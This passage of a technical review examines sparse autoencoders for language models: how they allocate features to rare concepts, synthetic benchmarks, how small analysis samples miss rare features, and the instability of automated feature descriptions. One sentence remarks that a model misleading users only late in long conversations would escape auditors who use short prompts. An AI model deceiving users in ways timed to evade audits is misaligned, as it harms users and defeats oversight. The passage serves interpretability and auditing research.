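A single continuous concept can take up most of an SAE's features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most frequent concept was continuous and every other concept needed exactly one feature. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features all went to the continuous one. The loss curve would not show this, because the loss in this regime still falls as a power law, with exponent $\beta$ instead of $\alpha$.

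Michaud and colleagues do not know whether this happens in real SAEs, and their own experiments give reasons to doubt it. The circle was artificial because every point was the same distance from the centre. Real concepts probably vary in strength too, which would spread the points between an inner and an outer edge. When the researchers varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They say this is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

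The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for real models are also uncertain. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, small enough to cause trouble if $\alpha$ is larger. To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of some Gemma Scope SAEs, a public set trained on Gemma 2, by firing rate. The rate fell as rank to the power of −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another, which they took to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because in their model frequency falls as rank to the power of $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and therefore smaller than $\beta$. A second estimate, which they describe as highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size and gives values of $\alpha$ from 0.07 to 0.34.

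If thousands of features shared one continuous concept, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Few features in the Gemma Scope SAEs did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 features nearly identical to a neighbour, but in the one SAE the researchers examined closely, those neighbours never fired across more than 250 million tokens. SAEs trained on an image model, Inception-v1, had many more near-duplicates. These might be a sign of continuous concepts, or they might just be copies, which the penalty in those SAEs does little to discourage.

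### Tests on data with known concepts

Researchers can test these ideas directly on artificial activations, because they choose the directions and frequencies themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 directions of unequal frequency, the most common occurring in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. It compared four SAE designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a separate firing threshold for each feature) and Matryoshka (which trains nested groups of features, so that the first group has to rebuild the activation as well as it can without the rest). All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

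An SAE can miss over 90% of the directions and still reconstruct the data fairly well, largely because some directions occur much more often than others. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all occurrences, so capturing only these would explain a little over half of the variance. The SAE can make up the rest by combining features that match no single direction. The TopK SAE recovered around five times as many directions as the other SAEs, but explained variance did not distinguish it from them.

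Explained variance was even more misleading when every direction occurred equally often. The BatchTopK SAE still explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the directions had a close match among its features. With so many directions in 100 dimensions, an SAE can apparently rebuild the activations in many ways without finding the true directions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a more realistic test. Its data have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 features, since an SAE for a language model presumably also has fewer features than the model has concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data. It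 assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent directions, as the allocation argument predicts, and presents evidence for this.

Again, the SAEs that explained the most variance didn't have the best features. They used Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, and their features matched the true directions poorly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best features despite poor reconstruction. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fitted the directions into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance while their features got worse.

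Even the best SAEs were imperfect on the directions they learned. A feature's F1 score is 1 if it fires on exactly the samples that contain its concept, and falls with misses and false alarms. The best average was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent directions, so the information needed to detect those concepts was available. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point to a cause that the allocation model leaves out. When an SAE has too few features, each one can lower the loss by mixing several concepts. A rare concept without its own feature may therefore be partly represented in the features for concepts it tends to occur with.

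### Rare but strong concepts in BatchTopK SAEs

A BatchTopK SAE compares feature values across a whole batch, so it could favour rare concepts whose features fire strongly. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call this an "activation lottery" and argue that it crowds out features that fire more often but less strongly.

The allocation argument suggests that favouring rare, strong directions over common, weak ones may be the right choice for reconstruction. In the artificial data that Oozeer and colleagues built, one group of directions occurred on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and another on 20% of samples with a typical strength of 0.2. Frequency times squared strength is 0.02 for the first group and 0.008 for the second, so missing a direction from the first group adds two and a half times as much reconstruction error as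 missing one from the second.

Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, first scores each feature across the whole batch and keeps a pool of the highest-scoring ones. It then applies the usual BatchTopK rule to the values of the features in that pool. A small pool should favour features that fire on many tokens. If a concept occurs on only one token in a batch, its feature would have to activate very strongly to get into the pool, so the method is unlikely to help with tail concepts and may well represent them worse.

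One of the scores is the square root of the sum of a feature's squared values across the batch. It ranks a feature with a value of 100 on 5% of the samples above one with a value of 10 on half of them, because the average squared value is 500 for the first and 50 for the second. Oozeer and colleagues give the opposite ranking. The score is close to the product of frequency and squared strength that the loss already depends on.

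The results are preliminary. On the artificial data, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 99% of the variance and the Sampled-SAEs trained poorly, so Oozeer and colleagues had not yet measured which combinations of frequency and strength each method recovered. On Pythia-160M, some versions of Sampled-SAE had two to three times as many features that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Some were also better at detecting concepts chosen in advance, while BatchTopK gave better reconstructions. The selection rule therefore affects how often features fire, but these results do not establish that strong, rare concepts had been crowding out useful common ones.

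### Correcting for frequency

Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND to counter the slow learning of rare features and the interference between overlapping ones. To speed up learning, it rescales the decoder's updates to cancel the effect of how often each feature fires. In the simplified case above, the error in a feature's direction then shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$, regardless of $p$. The cancellation is exact only if the method's running estimates of how often features fire, alone and together, match the current batch.

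BeFOND deals with interference by replacing the encoder with a calculation that it repeats several times for each activation. Once one feature accounts for part of the activation, the evidence for features that overlap with it gets weaker. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. Each explanation has a 29% probability when the roof is uninformative. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%, although the lawn is just as wet. They prove that most standard encoders can't exactly reproduce this effect when directions overlap, because each feature depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

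They tested BeFOND on the SynthSAEBench data with 16,384 features, one for every direction. If training were perfect and the directions did not interfere, no rare direction would be left without a feature. The table gives the average F1 score for the rarest quarter of the directions. The last column gives results for versions that Vafaii and colleagues retrained with a different number of active features and with measures against dead features.

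| Method | Standard version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| ReLU | 0.52 | Not tested |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | Not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | Not applicable |

About half of the features in the standard JumpReLU SAE were dead. The rarest direction should occur around 500 times in the million samples used to check this, so working features would have fired. One countermeasure was to point dead features at parts of the activations that the SAE was failing to rebuild. The large gains from retraining suggest much of the trouble with rare concepts in standard SAEs comes from how they are trained and could be fixed without a new design. Retraining also narrows BeFOND's lead from 0.55 over the standard Matryoshka SAE to about 0.1 over the retrained one, although each retrained version had only one run.

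BeFOND also recovered the most directions from the rarest fifth and detected them most accurately. A related method that also repeats its calculation for each activation, but learns its decoder with Adam, scored 0.73 on the rarest quarter. Repeated calculation therefore seems to provide some of the benefit even without the correction for frequency, though the two methods differ in other ways.

Even the rarest direction in this test is fairly common, occurring about once in 2,000 samples, or roughly 100,000 times in the 200 million samples used for training. If thulium occurs once in 100 million tokens, an SAE would need to be trained on 10 trillion tokens for thulium to appear 100,000 times.

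The tests on a real language model do not fill this gap, because they do not measure how performance changes with a concept's frequency. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. At the largest size, its best single feature for each of 113 classification tasks was right 78.9% of the time on average, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. It matched the Gemma Scope SAE of the same size after about 6 million tokens, while that SAE had trained on 8 billion. Faster learning also doesn't help with a concept that never appears in the training text, and a word that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 60% chance of being absent from a random 50 million.

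## What does a random sample of a dataset leave out?

An SAE may learn a clean feature for thulium, but researchers will overlook the feature if thulium never appears in their analysis sample.

A uniform random sample contains every concept in its correct proportion, on average, but a single sample can still miss rare concepts entirely. If a concept makes up one in ten million tokens of a dataset, samples of three million tokens contain an average of 0.3 mentions of it, and most contain none.

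### The chance of missing a concept

Let $p$ be the share of tokens on which a concept occurs and $n$ the number of tokens in the sample. The concept then occurs $np$ times on average. Each token has a chance of $1-p$ of not being an occurrence, so if the tokens are independent, the chance of missing the concept altogether is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of tokens, a random sample needs about $\ln(20)/p \approx 3/p$ tokens to have a 95% chance of including it at least once.

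Medical researchers use the same calculation in reverse. If none of $n$ patients has a certain side effect, the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or about $3/n$, as the highest plausible rate with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* applies this "rule of three" to large datasets and cautions that a count of zero is not evidence that something doesn't exist.

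Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature of many open SAEs, offers a realistic example. Its page for a San Francisco feature in an SAE for GPT-2 Small lists an analysis sample of 24,576 prompts, each 128 tokens long, from OpenWebText. That makes 3,145,728 tokens. The table shows what a uniform random sample of this size would contain, and how much text a researcher would need to do better:

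| Concept occurs once in | Average occurrences in the sample | Chance of at least one | Tokens for a 95% chance of one | Tokens for 20 on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 31 | Over 99.9% | 300,000 | 2 million |
| 1 million | 3.1 | 96% | 3 million | 20 million |
| 10 million | 0.31 | 27% | 30 million | 200 million |
| 100 million | 0.031 | 3% | 300 million | 2 billion |
| 1 billion | 0.0031 | 0.3% | 3 billion | 20 billion |

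If 1,000 different concepts each occur once in 10 million tokens, together they occur about 315 times in the sample, which is proportional to their frequency in the full dataset. But only about 270 of the concepts appear at all. A second sample of the same size would also contain about 270, and only about 73 would be in both.

One occurrence is rarely enough to work out what a feature stands for. If a concept occurs once in 10 million tokens, finding 20 examples takes 200 million tokens on average, or 64 times the Neuronpedia sample. A sample of 200 million tokens has only a slightly better than even chance of containing 20 or more examples. For a 95% chance, a researcher needs about 280 million tokens.

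### The samples behind public feature pages

The San Francisco feature is easy to find. Neuronpedia lists it as firing on 0.008% of tokens, or about 250 tokens in a sample of this size. It lists a San Francisco feature in one of the Llama Scope SAEs at 0.011%, or about 350 tokens.

The sample size changes little from one SAE to another. The GPT-2 SAE has 24,576 features, and that Llama Scope SAE has 32,768. Neuronpedia lists the same 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens for a Gemma Scope SAE and another Llama Scope SAE with about 131,000 features each. For an SAE on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, it lists 32,768 prompts, or about 4.2 million tokens.

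Whether the Neuronpedia sample is large enough depends on how rare the SAE's concepts are. Templeton and colleagues found that a Claude 3 Sonnet SAE with N alive features has an even chance of having a feature for a concept that occurs slightly less than once in N tokens. By this rule, if an SAE has 131,072 alive features, such a concept would occur about 24 times in the Neuronpedia sample, which is probably enough to describe it. With a million alive features, it would occur about three times. With 11.7 million, as in the largest Sonnet SAE, the expected number of occurrences is 0.27, so the concept would have only a 24% chance of appearing at all. If the rule holds for other models, the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of alive features to include as many examples of these concepts.

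The sample size can be changed. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source program that produces data for Neuronpedia pages, has a setting for the number of prompts, so a larger sample mainly requires more computing time. Neuronpedia also lets users type in their own text and see which features fire. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site offers this because the examples on which a feature fires most strongly can be misleading. Someone who already suspects that a feature stands for thulium can test it with a sentence about thulium instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample, but this doesn't help with a concept that nobody has thought of.

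### Rare words come in clusters

An article that mentions thulium once will probably mention it again, but the calculations so far treat each token as an independent draw. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this kind of repetition in Associated Press news stories. About 0.6% of stories mentioned Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama. If a second mention were as unlikely as the first, about 0.004% would have mentioned him twice. The actual figure was about 0.45%, more than 100 times higher.

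Church also split each story in half and checked how often a word in the first half reappeared in the second. In 1990, the name of the Haitian politician Aristide appeared in the second half of only 0.06% of stories. When it appeared in the first half, the chance rose to 90%. Ordinary words were much less clustered. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in 1990, but the chance of a repeat was 27% for "Kennedy" and 5% for "except".

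For words in general, the chance of a first mention depended heavily on how common the word was, but the chance of a repeat hardly did. A first mention therefore raises the chance of seeing a rare word by a much larger factor than it does for a common word. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) also reports that rarer words are generally more clustered. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009) found in *Beyond word frequency* that the type of word mattered more than its frequency, with names the most clustered, but they looked only at fairly common words in a 200-million-word online discussion of evolution and creationism. Whether type or frequency matters more, the name of an obscure metal is likely to be heavily clustered.

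To see what clustering does to a sample, suppose that researchers draw whole documents at random, and that a concept occurs $m$ times on average in each document that contains it. The expected number of occurrences is still $np$, but these now come from only $np/m$ documents on average, so

$$P(\text{missed}) \approx e^{-np/m}$$

A sample of $n$ tokens is only as likely to contain the concept as $n/m$ independent tokens. If $m$ is 10, a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens has a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 3.1 million, compared with 27% if the tokens were independent. A 95% chance takes 300 million tokens instead of 30 million, and finding examples in 20 different documents takes two billion on average.

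When a sample does include the concept, it contains about ten examples, all from one document. These examples could share an author, a subject and a style that have nothing to do with the feature, so a researcher who sees ten strong examples may overestimate the evidence. Counting documents as well as tokens would show that all the examples came from the same document.

### Cutting documents to 128 tokens

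Clustering is a good reason to sample a little text from many documents instead of all the text from a few. Church found "hostages" in 1,700 of the stories from 1990. Of these, 638 had it in both halves, 505 only in the first half and 557 only in the second. Someone who read just the first half of every story would have found 1,143 of the 1,700, or 67%. Someone who read half of the stories in full would have read about the same amount of text and found about 850.

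If each of Neuronpedia's 24,576 prompts comes from a different document, the sample covers far more documents than a sample of complete articles with the same number of tokens. Each document also contributes only 128 tokens, which leaves less room for repeats, so the loss from clustering is smaller than in the example with whole documents.

If researchers keep only the first 128 tokens of each document, about 100 English words, they get mostly titles, bylines, abstracts and opening paragraphs. A concept that usually comes up later is then rarer in the sample than in the dataset, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct this. In Church's example, a third of the stories with "hostages" had the word only in the second half, and 128 tokens is much less than half of most documents.

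Cutting each document into consecutive pieces of 128 tokens and sampling from all the pieces avoids that bias, but the model still doesn't receive the text before each piece. A language model of this kind computes the activation for a token from that token and the ones before it. A piece that begins "It is also used in portable X-ray machines" may be about thulium, but the model cannot determine that without the earlier text.

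Some concepts can't fit into a short prompt, such as a contradiction of something the writer said several pages earlier. Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for the Llama Scope SAE with the San Francisco feature, but only 128 tokens for each prompt in the sample used to analyze it. If the SAE learned a feature that needs 500 tokens of context, that feature might never fire properly in the sample, however many prompts the sample has. The GPT-2 SAE doesn't have this mismatch, because its context size is also 128 tokens.

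If a model starts to mislead the user only late in a long conversation, an auditor who uses 128-token prompts won't see it, because each prompt ends well before that point.

### Reading from the top of the file

A dataset of hundreds of billions of tokens is awkward to download in full, so reading only the first few million is convenient. Those tokens are a random sample only if someone has already shuffled the documents.

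The Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 English texts, is grouped by genre, with press articles at the beginning and fiction near the end. Church counted how often the word "said" appeared in each text. It appeared more than 15 times in many press and fiction texts, but hardly ever in many academic ones. Anyone who estimated its frequency from the first few dozen texts would have got a figure far too high for academic writing, and would not have seen any fiction.

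Datasets ordered by date have a similar problem. "Hostages" appeared in the second half of 1.5% of Associated Press stories in 1990 but 0.44% in 1993. "Aristide" was about six times as common in 1991 as in 1990. In the discussion group Altmann and colleagues studied, "theory" occurred about once in 820 words, but its uses came in bursts. They point out that an estimate of its frequency from a small sample would therefore depend greatly on where in the discussion the sample came from.

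The formula for the chance of missing a concept doesn't apply to an unshuffled dataset, because $p$ varies across the file. If all the urology papers are in the last tenth, a sample from the first nine tenths will contain none of them, however large it is. Researchers can fix this by drawing documents at random from the whole dataset. Mixing a few thousand neighbouring documents as they arrive is not enough when similar documents are grouped in much larger blocks. Researchers can also read the whole dataset in chunks, or sample each genre separately.

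### How the number of distinct concepts grows

A random sample that is too small for one rare concept is too small for many others. If concept $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the expected number of distinct concepts in $n$ tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[S(n)] = \sum_i \big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big)$$

The first tokens bring in new concepts quickly. Later ones mostly repeat what the sample already contains, and the new concepts are increasingly rare.

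Nobody has a list of all the $p_i$, but there is a way to predict the growth without one. It goes back to butterflies. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping them in Malaya and then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount, Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later found a simple answer:

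$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

To see why this works, take a species that the first trip would catch $\lambda$ times on average. If catches are independent, the chance of catching it exactly $i$ times is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i/i!$. The chance that the first trip misses it and a second trip, $t$ times as long, finds it is

$$e^{-\lambda}\big(1-e^{-t\lambda}\big) = e^{-\lambda}\left(t\lambda - \frac{t^2\lambda^2}{2!} + \frac{t^3\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots\right)$$

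Apart from the sign, each term on the right is $t^i$ times the chance of catching the species exactly $i$ times. Adding up over all species, and using the observed number $\Phi_i$ of species caught $i$ times in place of the expected number, gives the estimate of new species:

$$U = t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Efron and Thisted, 1976) applies this to Shakespeare. His known works contain 884,647 words, of which 31,534 are different (counting "girl" and "girls" as two). He used 14,376 of these only once and 4,343 only twice. If someone discovered an equal amount of new Shakespeare, the formula predicts that it would contain about 11,430 words he had not used before (with a standard error of 178), a little over a third of the number of different words in his known works.

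The formula breaks down when the new sample is larger than the old one, because $t^i$ then grows rapidly and makes the sum unstable. Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to reduce this instability and proved that the resulting estimates work for $t$ up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size. Squaring the sample size therefore only doubles this limit, and they also proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. A researcher therefore can't use a sample of a few million tokens to predict how many new concepts a trillion would contain.

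Predicting further ahead requires an assumption about the rare items, usually that their frequencies follow a power law. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, shows that a very simple method then works well. If a sample contains $S$ distinct items, of which $\Phi_1$ occur once, the number of new items in further text $r$ times as long is about

$$S\big((1+r)^{\alpha}-1\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Phi_1}{S}$$

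For Shakespeare, $\alpha$ is 0.46, so doubling the text should add about 11,700 new words, which is within 3% of the other estimate. Getting ten times as many distinct words would take more than 150 times as much text. If concepts behave like Shakespeare's vocabulary, the amount of text needed to find each new concept rises steeply as the analysis sample grows.

### Estimating the unseen share

The items that occur once also show how much of the text the sample fails to cover. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gives the chance that the next item is new as approximately

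$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of distinct items seen exactly once and $N$ is the total number of items in the sample, repeats included. Good credited the idea to Alan Turing, and the result is now called the Good–Turing estimate. One way to understand it is to take each word out of the sample in turn and ask whether it would be new to the rest. It would be new only if it occurs once, and this is true of $n_1$ of the $N$ words.

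For Shakespeare, the estimate is 14,376 divided by 884,647, or 1.6%, so words he had already used would make up about 98.4% of a newly discovered play. Yet Efron and Thisted estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that appear nowhere in his works. That is more than the number that do appear, so a sample can cover almost all of the running text and still miss over half of the vocabulary.

Good also points out that the raw frequency of a rare item is a poor estimate. An item that occurs $r$ times in a sample should occur about

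$$r^* = (r+1)\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

times in another sample of the same size. For the words that Shakespeare used once, this gives $2 \times 4{,}343 / 14{,}376$, or 0.6. The reason is selection: a word on the list of those seen once has usually been a little lucky to get there. So a sample makes the rare concepts it misses look non-existent and the ones it catches look more common than they are.

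These formulas assume random samples, so clustering makes their estimates wrong when the unit is the token. If a rare word occurs ten times in the only document that contains it, it doesn't count as seen once, so $n_1$ is too small and the formulas underestimate the unseen share. Eriksson recommends treating the group as the unit. Butterflies of one species tend to turn up together, so it is more plausible to treat different days as independent than different specimens. For text, the corresponding unit is the document.

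A researcher could use the same idea on an SAE by counting the features that fired in exactly one document. Dividing that count by the number of documents gives roughly the number of new features to expect in the next document. If 2,000 features (an invented figure) each fired in only one of Neuronpedia's 24,576 prompts, and every prompt came from a different document, the next prompt would bring 0.08 new features on average, or about one every 12 prompts. That would be a clear sign that the sample was too small. The calculation doesn't require features to fire independently of one another.

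This kind of estimate works only if the new text is like the old. Efron and Thisted warned that their prediction would fail if the newly discovered Shakespeare turned out to be all business letters. We can't use an estimate from web pages to predict how many new features would fire on urology papers or chatbot conversations.

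## How does the choice of text change what a feature is taken to mean?

Researchers can misinterpret a feature even when their sample includes its concept. For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe the same feature of an SAE for Pythia-160M separately from each of four collections of text. The description from the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, scientific papers and code, was of bacterial species, often in the context of infection. The descriptions from C4, a collection of web pages, and from Wikipedia were also about disease, but the one from GitHub code was about computer viruses.

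The feature probably responds to something broader, such as infection of any kind. Someone who had only seen the code would have no reason to suspect that.

### From passages to a description

In automated interpretation, researchers collect passages on which a feature fires, have a language model describe what the passages share, and test the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of this process.

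Paulo and colleagues took passages from 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a large collection of web text, split into 256-token pieces. For each feature, they showed the language model 40 passages of 32 tokens and marked the tokens where the feature fired. This costs about $200 for a million features.

To test the description, they have a language model read it and try to predict how the feature behaves on a set of passages. There are several ways to turn the predictions into a score. Van der Ben and colleagues used four:

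| Score | What the language model does | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the feature fires | Correlation with the real values, from −1 to 1 |
| Detection | Sorts passages into those where the feature fires and those where it doesn't | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
| Purity | Labels which passages contain the concept, to check whether these are the ones where the feature is strongest | 0 to 1 |

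The text from the first step determines which concepts can appear. The selection in the second step determines how much of the feature's behaviour the description covers, and the test passages determine which mistakes the score can reveal.

A wrong description can get a perfect score, depending on the test passages. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and several of his colleagues, describes a detection test with 50 passages on which the feature fires and 20 random ones on which it doesn't. Suppose an SAE has a thulium feature, all 50 passages come from urology papers, and the feature is wrongly described as "surgical lasers". The language model will accept all 50 passages and almost certainly reject the 20 random ones, because hardly any text is about surgical lasers.

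Only a passage about some other surgical laser could expose the mistake. If one passage in 10,000 is about such a laser, the chance that 20 random passages include one is 0.2%. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test, and that the test gets weaker as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. It also tried taking counterexamples from features that point in similar directions, which is better for rare concepts. But that version did not fully account for similar features firing on the same text, and EleutherAI left the results out of its main findings.

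### The strongest passages or the whole range?

The simplest way to choose passages is to take those on which the feature fires most strongly. This can make the feature's description too narrow. If a feature responds to lasers in general but most strongly to thulium lasers, the top ten passages may all be about thulium lasers.

The alternative is to sample by activation level. Researchers take all the passages on which the feature fires, rank them from weakest to strongest activation, divide them into ten equal groups, and draw the same number from each. EleutherAI draws five passages from each group for its detection test.

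EleutherAI illustrates the two possible errors with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad because it covers many passages where the feature doesn't fire, and "*stop* after *don't*" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

For GPT-2 SAEs, descriptions written from only the passages that activated a feature most strongly scored worse than those written from a random sample of all the passages. EleutherAI notes that this makes sense because the test passages also came from the whole range of activation strengths. A test that used only the strongest activations might well have favoured the narrower descriptions.

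Sampling the whole range also has a drawback, because weak activations often have less to do with the feature's main concept, especially in smaller SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that drawing from all ten groups can produce descriptions too broad to be informative. Descriptions based on random samples covered more varied passages but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well. Those based only on the strongest passages were concise and specific but missed part of the range. So no method is best for every feature. It may be worth writing one description from the strongest passages and another from the whole range, since a large difference between them would be a warning.

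When a concept is rare, researchers may not be able to choose which passages to use. Describing a feature from 40 passages and testing the description on 50 others takes 90 passages. If the feature fires in one passage per 10 million tokens, finding 90 takes about 900 million tokens. With a much smaller sample, researchers have to use whatever passages they find, and three passages are too few to divide into ten groups.

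### Features that never get a score

A feature that never fires in the sample gets no description and no score, so it has no effect on the average. Paulo and colleagues counted how often this happens for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google. The figures are averages over the model's layers, for samples of 10 million tokens:

| Text | Length of each piece | Features that fired rarely (about 200 times or fewer) | Features that never fired |
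|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | Not reported | 5% |
| The Pile | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |

Switching from RedPajama-v2 to the Pile, which is closer to the text these SAEs were trained on, reduced the share of silent features from 15% to 1% without using more tokens. Using longer pieces of text, which matched the length used in training, also helped. Most of the features that looked dead on short pieces of RedPajama-v2 were therefore working, but the sample didn't contain what they respond to. In SAEs with about 16,000 features, which were less affected, only around 10% of features fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2.

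Van der Ben and colleagues used samples of 10,000 passages with 32 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens, about a tenth of the usual Neuronpedia sample. They picked 2,000 features at random from a 65,536-feature SAE for the open model Apertus-8B. Only 264 of these fired strongly enough to count in at least one of four collections of text, and only 130 did so in at least ten passages. The smaller SAE for Pythia-160M did better, with 258 out of 300.

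They attribute the low number for Apertus to a low average firing rate, 0.24% of tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, because a feature with that rate would fire about 780 times in 320,000 tokens. A minority of features must account for most of the firing, unless the cut-off excluded many features that fired weakly.

In either case, the average scores for Apertus describe at most 13% of the features in the original selection, presumably the most common or strongest ones. The rest could have scored better or worse. The same problem affects any average score for an SAE, and it is worse for larger SAEs because they have more rare features.

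### Does the same feature get the same score twice?

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much scores depend on the method by scoring the same features repeatedly and changing one thing at a time. They varied the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code), the passages drawn from one corpus, the language model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description. They also compared three SAE designs.

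They measured stability with the intraclass correlation. This takes all the variation in the scores and asks how much of it consists of lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among repeated scores of the same feature. The correlation is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time. It is close to 0 if a feature's scores differ from one another as much as they differ from the scores of other features. Van der Ben and colleagues call a correlation below 0.5 poor.

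Changing the corpus affected simulation scores much more than rewording the description did. The scores correlated at 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus across rewordings, but at only 0.03 and 0.16 across corpora. Detection scores were slightly more stable across corpora, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.41. Averages partly hide these changes, because the average detection score on Pythia only ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 across the four corpora while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

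A feature can also get a good score with very different descriptions. One Apertus feature was described as headings and titles on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each description was tested on passages from the corpus it came from, so it only had to fit that corpus. A high score is therefore evidence about how the feature behaves on one kind of text, and a researcher who quotes the description should also name the corpus.

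### Noise or specialisation?

A feature's score may change between corpora because the feature really is clearer in some kinds of text than in others. For example, a feature for legal terms may be clear and consistent in contracts but fire on odd fragments in computer code. The low correlation would then reflect a real property of the feature. The comparison covered only features that fired in all four corpora, which excludes the most specialised ones, but the remaining features could still vary in this way.

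Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but argue that it can't explain everything. They regard the Pile and C4 as two general web collections, so if specialisation were the main cause, the same features should score highest on both. They report that the overlap between the ten features with the highest simulation scores on each collection was only 0.68 times the level expected by chance. They conclude that much of the instability is noise from the passages each sample happens to contain.

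This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper gives 0.68 for both models, but its appendix lists 0.68 as the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and 0.97 for Apertus. The 0.68 figure may not describe the Pile and C4 specifically. The Pile also contains a lot of text that isn't from ordinary web pages. Comparing two separate samples from the same corpus would be a better test, because specialisation could not explain any difference between them.

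*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports a test of this kind on individual weights of language models instead of SAE features. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, about 85–90% of the spread in interpretability scores persisted when the test sample changed, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. SAE features could behave like the weights in either kind of model.

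### What happened when the passages changed?

Van der Ben and colleagues did redraw passages within one corpus, but in a more limited way. For each feature, they took the 100 passages with the strongest activations and picked ten of them at random, five times over. They then estimated how much of the total variation in scores came from each source. The percentages in the main text differ somewhat from those in the appendix:

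| Score and model | Source of variation | Share in the main text | Share in the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | Passages drawn | 59% | 50% |
| Purity, Pythia | Passages drawn | 67% | 63% |
| Purity, Apertus | Passages drawn | 62% | 62% |
| Detection, Apertus | Corpus | 50% | 46% |

The SAE design never accounted for more than 15%, so a researcher who compares two SAEs on one sample from one corpus could easily mistake a difference in passages for a difference in SAE quality.

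However, the large shares for the draw look suspicious. These are the average simulation scores over all the features in each draw:

| Draw | Pythia | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Fifth | −0.12 | −0.13 |

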